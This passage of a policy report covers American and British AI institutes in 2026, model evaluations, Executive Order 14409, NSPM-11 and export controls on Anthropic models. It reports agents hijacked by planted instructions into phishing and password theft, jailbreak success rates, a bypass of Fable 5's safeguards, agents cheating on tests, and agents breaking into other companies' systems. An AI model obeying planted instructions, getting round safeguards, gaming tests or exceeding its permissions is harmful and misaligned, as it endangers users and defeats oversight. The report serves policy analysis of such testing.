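On 12 October he sounded more willing to act, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors after earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. Unlike the factory inspectors, the institute's more than a hundred experts have no law to enforce in 2026. Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but he had no power to make them comply.

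The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the nearest thing to an AI law. It would tighten rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the government said it would explore using the bill and the wider rules around it to protect essential services against loss of control, which it defined as autonomous systems evading human oversight, and would look at how organisations could report near misses.

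This is a small step for the hazard frame, because a near miss caused by an AI agent may involve no attacker. But the bill mainly covers organisations that run important services. A hospital might have to report that an agent had disabled its systems, while the company that built the agent would still have no duty to submit it for testing.

Burnham did not close that gap on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. At home, he promised to pass the cyber bill, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the institute. Khan objected the next day in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that "principles are not laws".

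## What the US institute has done since the change of name

In March 2025, about three months before Lutnick renamed the American institute, Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the institute's outside research partners. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted from them, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

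These partners belonged to a consortium formed during the Biden administration. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal work on AI safety in 2023, recalls that more than 200 organisations joined at the start and worked on child safety, biodefence and ways to trace synthetic images and text (Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Membership had passed 290 by March 2026, so few members seem to have left because of the new vocabulary. NIST has since relaunched the consortium to focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

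Another part of NIST continued to work on some of the subjects the institute dropped. In a presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described work by its Information Technology Laboratory, a separate unit, on detecting deepfakes and on AI's "positive or negative impacts". Of the institute's own five focus areas, three served dominance (spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China) and two served security (deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries).

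### Leadership and money

The institute lost two directors in 2026. In April the government hired Collin Burns and removed him within days. According to Washington Post sources cited in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

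Raman was still doing both jobs in November, when the Associated Press described the institute as "tiny" and reported that other staff had left too. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the same story (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The British institute has a broader research programme, but the American one must assess models from rival countries as well as from the leading American companies.

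In the autumn the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in under 18 months. The change followed Trump's order to say "super intelligence" and altered little else. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties that Lutnick set out in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

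### The tests of Chinese models

The institute's best-known work is a series of public reports on Chinese models. The first, on 30 September 2025, compared three models from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Testers used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that the institute had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

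- **Performance:** The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost:** One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- **Hijacking:** Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
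- **Jailbreaking:** With a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- **Censorship:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The hijacking and jailbreaking figures measure different dangers. In a hijacking, the user is the victim. For example, a company might ask an agent to summarise its email, not knowing that one message contains hidden instructions to forward the company's passwords. Jailbreaking is an attack by the user on the model's own safeguards. The hijacking result matters most to a business choosing a model. The jailbreaking result is less useful for judging the danger from determined criminals, because they can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model anyway.

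#### How far behind is China?

In May 2026, the institute published its next major report on DeepSeek, which estimated China's lag in months. The institute used a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different exams. Each model has an ability, *θ*, and each task has a difficulty, *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The institute estimated these numbers from 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale like chess ratings, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

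DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, so the institute put the lag at eight months. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months.

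Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but fell far behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and a programming test the institute had never published. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, or those tests may have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. The institute chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which stopped it from picking the ones that made V4 look worst. But it weighted five subjects equally, and different weights would produce a different number of months.

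In July the institute assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and that it was about six months behind the leading American models overall but only about four months behind in hacking. The table gives some of the scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), rounded to whole percentages.

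| Test | Mythos Preview (US) | GPT-5.5 (US) | GLM-5.2 (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 57 | 41 | 21 | Not given |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 66 | 71 | 39 | 32 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 80 | 78 | 42 | 44 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93 | 96 | 91 | 90 |
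| School mathematics competition (PUMaC) | 98 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it did not refuse any of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated bad intent. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

### Competition or security?

The obvious criticism of these reports is that they advertise American companies. Lutnick encouraged this reading when he announced the DeepSeek results, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The institute also tracked price and the growth in downloads of DeepSeek's models, neither of which has anything to do with whether a model is safe. Its censorship test covered only one government's narratives.

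The reply is that the weaknesses are real, whatever the tester's motives. The institute ran the same attacks on American models, and a business is harmed if its agent hands over its passwords. The institute also began using this method under Biden, publishing its first experiments on hijacking in January 2025, before anyone had asked it to prove American superiority.

The later reports support this defence, because they contain results an advertiser would have left out. DeepSeek V4 cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, although the closed American models better resisted attacks the institute's software designed for each target. For the mathematics tests, the institute used a prompt from Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5–10% lower. The GLM-5.2 assessment concentrates on ability,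 hacking, hijacking and safeguards, and has no sections on price, downloads or party narratives.

The measurements look sound, and the 2026 reports are more useful to a security specialist than the first one was. The competitive bias lies more in what the institute publishes. It can publicly report the flaws it finds in Chinese models, but its agreements with American developers provide for telling them about flaws in confidence. This sensibly gives American companies time to repair the flaws, but buyers reading the public reports will learn more about Chinese weaknesses than American ones.

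### The tests of American models

On 5 May 2026 the institute announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, which it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The five companies include most of the leading American developers, so the institute had wider access than under Biden, although that access was still voluntary.

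The new agreements let the institute examine models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers want such versions because when a model refuses a question about nerve agents, they can't tell whether it could answer, and a thief who stole the weights might be able to find out. The institute's agreements with companies also suspend the usual terms of service, so that its staff can try to break a model's safeguards without violating the contract.

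In its GLM-5.2 assessment, the institute compared abilities using versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their usual external filters. It did not remove the models' trained tendency to refuse, so the American scores in the table may still understate what somebody could get from a stolen copy.

The institute shares much of this work with TRAINS, the taskforce on national security risks that it set up in November 2024. By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. It is unclear how much the taskforce had grown, because NIST's March presentation still listed only the founding members, and the higher figure may count bodies such as the National Security Agency separately from their parent departments. The taskforce survived the change of government and continues its original work of running joint tests and passing the findings to agencies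 that can use them.

The institute also builds tests with private companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which specialises in testing and evaluation, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem under a partnership with the institute that began in February 2025. Its 600 questions cover knowledge with both good and bad uses, such as a process that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models often recognised that a question was dangerous but answered it anyway, and that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. This failure of judgement could help a malicious user without any jailbreak.

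#### What the institute tests for

Almost all of these tests concern what a malicious person could do with a model or to it. The institute's national security evaluations cover hacking, chemistry and biology. Its draft guidance of November 2026 covers uplift, which is how much a model helps its user, for good or bad purposes, rather than what the model might do unprompted.

The clearest exception is its research on agents that cheat on tests, for example by finding an answer online instead of solving the problem. No attacker is involved, and an agent that breaks the rules to score well in a test may break more important ones in real use. The institute published this research before the agent breaches of summer 2026, and in October it helped write the guidance on "control incidents". But it has published nothing like the British institute's tests of whether unreleased models would sabotage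 research or attack other systems without permission. It may run such tests in private, although its list of duties doesn't include them.

### The halt on publication

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, describes the halt as a pause while agencies put the order into effect. Officials were worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The institute was to continue testing models and sharing its results inside government.

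The halt was also part of a dispute over who should do the testing. Trump had given the new classified cyber benchmarks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Some officials thought this assigned a new group to work that the institute was already doing, according to the Journal's sources.

Senator Budd (2026) sent his objection to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June. Besides making the security case for the institute, he argued that private researchers and companies build on what it publishes, so their work would slow if the government stopped publishing.

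#### Has publication resumed?

The institute has resumed some publication. On 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported halt, it released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026). The full document included hacking scores for Mythos Preview, one of the models whose abilities had prompted the secrecy. Officials may have lifted the halt, made an exception for the reports on Chinese models that the AI Action Plan had called for, or never meant the halt to cover such reports.

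On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". That is too strong for the year as a whole, but fairly accurate for model assessments after July. In November the institute's website still featured the GLM-5.2 report as its latest news. Since July the institute has published mostly on methods. It released the incident guidance in October and the draft on uplift in November, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Scale, not the institute, published the DualChem results. By early December the institute had not published its findings on the newest American models.

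### Should the results be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a chemical weapon may itself contain useful instructions. Questions also lose their value once developers can train on them. Max Fenkell of Scale said the company had withheld DualChem's data so that no model would have seen the questions before. Companies also have a fair claim to secrecy, since they might stop supplying unreleased models if the government disclosed their technical details.

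The GLM-5.2 report said that the model would help build attacks on software, but it included no usable attack. Criminals can learn from such a report which model to choose. However, they could find that out for themselves with an open-weight model, and defenders need the information just as much.

Taylor wants the institute to publish some evaluations alongside the classified ones, starting with biodefence, child safety and synthetic material. Opponents say that publication shows an adversary what to evade. Taylor points out that the encryption methods that protect federal systems are public, and that people trust them partly because outsiders have spent years trying to break them.

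His comparison works better for testing methods than for dangerous findings. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret. If testers find that a model can design a new toxin, nothing equivalent to a key keeps people safe once the details are published, and publishing them would make the danger worse. But this only justifies withholding the details. The institute could still say that it had tested a model, which kinds of danger it looked for, how the model compared with earlier ones and how uncertain the result was.

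Secrecy is most harmful when the institute tests closed American models. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the institute's tests, so others would probably discover a false claim about it. But few outsiders can get an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. If the institute missed a danger in one, or softened its findings to please the company, nobody outside could tell.

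In the autumn, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House or the technology industry might influence the institute's findings. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both groups could be right, and publishing the results would be the simplest protection against interference. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

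The rules for review are also secret. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that a classified threshold for "covered frontier models" lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the framework or the results, an outsider can't tell whether a model passed a demanding review or a brief one.

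### The institute's place in reviewing new models

The Commerce Department was still running the voluntary reviews of new models in October 2026 and had used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to sources cited in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Curi does not name the institute, but it very likely does at least some of the technical work, because it is the part of the department with testing agreements and specialist staff. For the same reason, Davis Wright Tremaine had predicted in June that the institute would keep a meaningful role.

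The institute's formal authority is narrower. It leads unclassified evaluations, but Executive Order 14409 makes other agencies responsible for the classified benchmarks and the threshold for covered models. Сизов notes that in July the White House also left the institute off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating repairs to software flaws. The institute can warn a company or another agency about a dangerous model, but it can't delay the model's release.

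Even this role is unsettled. Scott Kupor, who helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, told Axios in October that the government might divide AI regulation among several agencies. The task force has 120 days to do its work, so the institute may not know until early 2027 which part of its role, if any, it will keep.

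## How security powers were used on frontier models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. Within four months the Trump administration had designed a review for frontier models, told defence and intelligence agencies to use only AI they could control, and caused Anthropic to withdraw two products worldwide. Trump had revoked Biden's order, the main American safety rule for frontier developers, on his first day back in office. Officials instead relied on powers over cybersecurity, defence and exports. Their new methods could stop a model within hours, which Biden's order had not allowed. But these methods dealt mostly with hacking, and officials published few rules about when they would use them.

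### Why Mythos changed the debate

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers discover them. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure banks were preparing for Mythos and similar models.

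Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. A bank executive can worry about flaws on this scale without believing that AI might escape human control. Hacking has identifiable attackers and victims, and officials already had agencies for dealing with it.

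Mythos also showed that one company's restraint could achieve little, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its abilities by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By then the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to have early access to models but no power to block their release. Axios contrasted these plans with Vance's speech in Paris 15 months earlier.

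Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the privacy association IAPP, an earlier draft asked developers to submit models 90 days ahead, but the final version cut this to 30. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the order balanced innovation with security and would cement American dominance in AI and cybersecurity.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Much of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns ordinary cyber defence. Trump told agencies to strengthen their networks and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. He also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

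The section on frontier models sets out a process with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a threshold for concern.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
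4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to help them protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, and public release may come later. A developer that followed the whole process would give its model first to the government, then to selected defenders and finally to everyone else. This order is meant to give a bank or power company time to repair its systems before criminals can get the same tool. Anthropic had already done something similar with Mythos.

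Trump added that nothing in this section authorised a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because officials could still use a different law to restrict a model, as they did ten days later.

Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that developers can't choose whether their models are labeled as covered. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that the NSA applies the label using a secret benchmark that developers can't contest. The label carries no duties under the order, so his objection matters most if customers, insurers or other agencies begin to treat covered models differently.

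A more practical problem is that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides who meets it, so nobody outside government can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a check by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do secret work and don't depend on AI developers for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. An extra assessor would take time, but with published criteria a power company left off the list would at least know what it had to change.

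The Congressional Research Service said the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or 30 days was too short. It also warned that collecting details of models and cyber threats in federal systems would create a target for attackers. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in 2027.

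#### How it differs from Biden's order

| | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Public interim threshold based on computing power | Classified threshold based on hacking ability |
| Dangers named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, evasion of human control | Advanced cyber abilities |
| What developers do | Must report training plans, security measures and red-team results | May give the government access for up to 30 days |
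| Who decides coverage | Commerce Department | NSA director |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The Congressional Research Service saw in the new order a continuing shift from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security, such as protecting them from attack. It compared covered models to sensors and lasers, which have civilian and military uses and whose export many countries control under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

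Trump's order improves on Biden's in two ways. It uses a model's capabilities as the test, rather than computing power, which Biden's threshold used as a rough guide. It also offers government testers access to the model itself, when under Biden's rule they received only the developer's report.

But a developer can now refuse to cooperate. Biden's reporting duty also applied to companies that were still planning to train a model, so officials could learn about systems that might never go on sale. Trump's 30-day period counts back from a release, so it doesn't cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

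Trump also told the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to take data. This is a sensible response to misuse, but it is much less useful if an agent breaks into a computer without being told to, since prosecutors would have trouble finding anyone who intended the crime.

### Controllable AI for the national security agencies

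Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a directive on AI in defence and intelligence, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its main aim was to speed up the use of AI. Agencies were to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to change their purchasing rules within 120 days so they could adopt new models quickly from several suppliers.

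But Trump also required every AI system these agencies adopt to be designed to have four properties, which the memorandum defines:

- **Reliability:** The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** It keeps performing under varied conditions, including ones outside its intended use.
- **Steerability:** People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
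- **Controllability:** People can monitor what it does and take corrective action.

These requirements cover dangers that don't come from an adversary. Steerability is close to what researchers call alignment, and an agent that hid its actions from its operators would not be controllable. Under the memorandum, accidental malfunctions count as AI incidents, as attacks do, and agencies must prioritise research on all four properties. The AI Action Plan had presented similar research mainly as a way to get more use out of AI, but Trump now made control a condition of using it.

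The memorandum's demand for control is hard to reconcile with its demand for speed. Bengio and his colleagues had found that no current technique could ensure the reliability that critical uses require, so officers who applied the demand for control literally would have to keep today's models out of many military tasks. If they took "without delay" literally, they would use the models anyway. Much therefore depends on the test methods that defence and intelligence officials had to submit within 120 days. The memorandum requires these methods to be published only "where appropriate".

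Trump told the Defense Department to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and then review it every year. He also wrote that agencies must not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused him of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

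The memorandum's requirements apply to AI that the national security agencies adopt, so they protect the public only indirectly. A hospital using the same model benefits only if the developer makes the improvements for all its customers.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and passed many requests about hacking and biology to an older, weaker model.

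On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

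The Commerce Department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that other companies' public models could do the same work. It argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model.

A ban based on nationality is a strange response to a dangerous model. If Anthropic had been able to identify its customers' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. But the letter's terms would have shut out the British institute's British staff, even though the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release.

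#### The terms of the return

The government relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

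By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company made four commitments to the government:

- to provide early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
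- to report serious jailbreaks quickly and share the new safeguards for testing;
- to supply staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It isn't clear how many of these commitments the government demanded. Some continued earlier work. Wingrove and Metz (2026) could not establish in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. Still, the first commitment is very close to what Executive Order 14409 asked developers to offer voluntarily.

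Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the order, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer can still refuse the review, but it must now consider whether a letter from Commerce might follow.

#### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. One of the provisions he cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied the letter to foreigners of every nationality.

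The main legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when Fable answers a foreigner's question. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Fable user sees only the answers, not the model's weights, design or code. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

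The government's best reply is probably that a rival can use distillation, training its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. If a Chinese laboratory can copy Fable's abilities this way, giving it access may be almost equivalent to a transfer. But the Harvard Law Review points out that the deemed-export rule excludes finished software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with great effort. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter for model access but not for finished software.

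Commerce might have had a clearer basis if model weights had already been on its list of controlled items. Biden's chip-export rule would have added them, but Trump's officials dropped it in May 2025.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Whatever the courts decide, a safety policy built on export law gives officials no direct way to keep a dangerous model from Americans at home, because that law restricts foreigners' access.

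### Security measure or political pressure?

Officials described the June order as a response to risk. Asked at the House hearing about reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had made its own assessment, and that the US institute is the body that does such work. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order, because letters of this kind don't require it.

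The suspicion of political pressure comes mainly from Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the administration. In March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a threat to its best products gave officials a great deal of leverage. Lutnick added to the suspicion when Fable returned by writing that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers use that word in a quite different sense.

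In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says that the US institute's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers already thought so on 12 June, their assessment was a weak basis for a worldwide shutdown. But Anthropic is not a neutral source, and officials could reasonably think that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model with these abilities.

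OpenAI's experience is probably the best evidence that the concern was real. It had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, but in late June it limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic received a legal order, while OpenAI received a request. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, his refusal is enough to explain the difference, without assuming a grudge. The evidence suggests that the security worry was real, that the response was hasty and disproportionate, and that the earlier feud made both sides less willing to trust each other. It doesn't show that security was only a pretext.

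Members of Congress from both parties worried more about the method. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export controls with consequences for the whole industry. At the July hearing, the Democrat Gregory Meeks complained that officials were making major policy in private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not mean more national security.

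### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government used national security powers both to punish Anthropic for limiting how its models were used and to demand stronger safeguards on them. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Contract talks broke down, and in March the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and began moving to other suppliers. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models because people might get round their safeguards.

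The two positions are compatible if the government's main concern is who sets the limits. Commerce wanted to stop hostile users from getting past Anthropic's restrictions, while the Pentagon wanted to be exempt from them.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that generals need to know a tool will work in a war, and that voters can remove a president but not a software company. NSPM-11 makes this case by appealing to an unbroken chain of command from the democratic process to the soldiers in the field. On this view, the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and a supplier should not add its own limits.

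Anthropic's case is strongest where the law is unclear or the technology is unreliable. A developer usually knows better than its customers where its model fails, and its refusal to supply the model for autonomous weapons may accurately reflect what the model can safely do. Engineers in other industries routinely set such limits. The argument is weaker for surveillance, because a model may do that job well, in which case the objection is moral or political.

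Trump took the Pentagon's side in his memorandum NSPM-11. He told agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that "no commercial entity or adversary" could disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis links this clause directly to the Anthropic dispute, according to a summary from Fudan University. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

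This clause may work against the demand for controllable AI. If a developer discovers that its model behaves dangerously, switching it off remotely is one of the quickest ways to limit the damage. Under NSPM-11, the developer would have to persuade the government first. This requirement protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, but it makes their safety depend on whether officials notice the fault or believe the company's warning.

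By late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get round the Pentagon's label on Anthropic and use the company's new models, according to Axios. The government apparently considered one of them, Mythos, too useful for defending networks to go without.

### The unpublished testing framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but it would not say what was in the document. This was days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the tests would measure hacking abilities.

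The benchmark is classified, but nothing in the executive order makes the framework secret. Asked about this, an official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would broadcast them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). This answer did little to explain why the framework was withheld. Fortune (2026) could not tell whether officials were protecting national security or avoiding comments from outside experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

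People who attended or heard about briefings at the White House on 4 August described some of the contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- It excludes open-weight models.
- During the review, models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.
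- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This lets testers examine nearly the same product customers will get. But a company that has already set a launch date will find serious problems expensive to fix, and officials will find it harder to ask for fixes.

The largest gap is the exclusion of open-weight models. Because nobody can recall published weights, a review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Export controls may not cover open models either, because the rules exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely. The exclusion fits the administration's wish to spread American open models, and perhaps few of those models were good enough at hacking to cause alarm. But the British institute's tests suggested that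 open models would catch up within months. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials told companies on the day of the briefings that they were considering an extension to open models.

#### Objections from both sides

People who agree on little else about AI objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had welcomed Vance's speech in Paris, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" and might end up with a more burdensome policy than Biden's. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn which companies took part or how the government reached its decisions.

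Thierer's description is a fair account of how a company with a very capable model might see its position after the June order, but it is too strong if it means that every developer needs permission. Semafor reported industry concerns that small developers left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

A Semafor columnist offered a more relaxed explanation, that the government had little to hide because it had not yet worked out a serious method. That may well be true, since aviation authorities also had to learn how to inspect aircraft. But an unfinished method would be a good reason to publish, because outside specialists could then help improve it.

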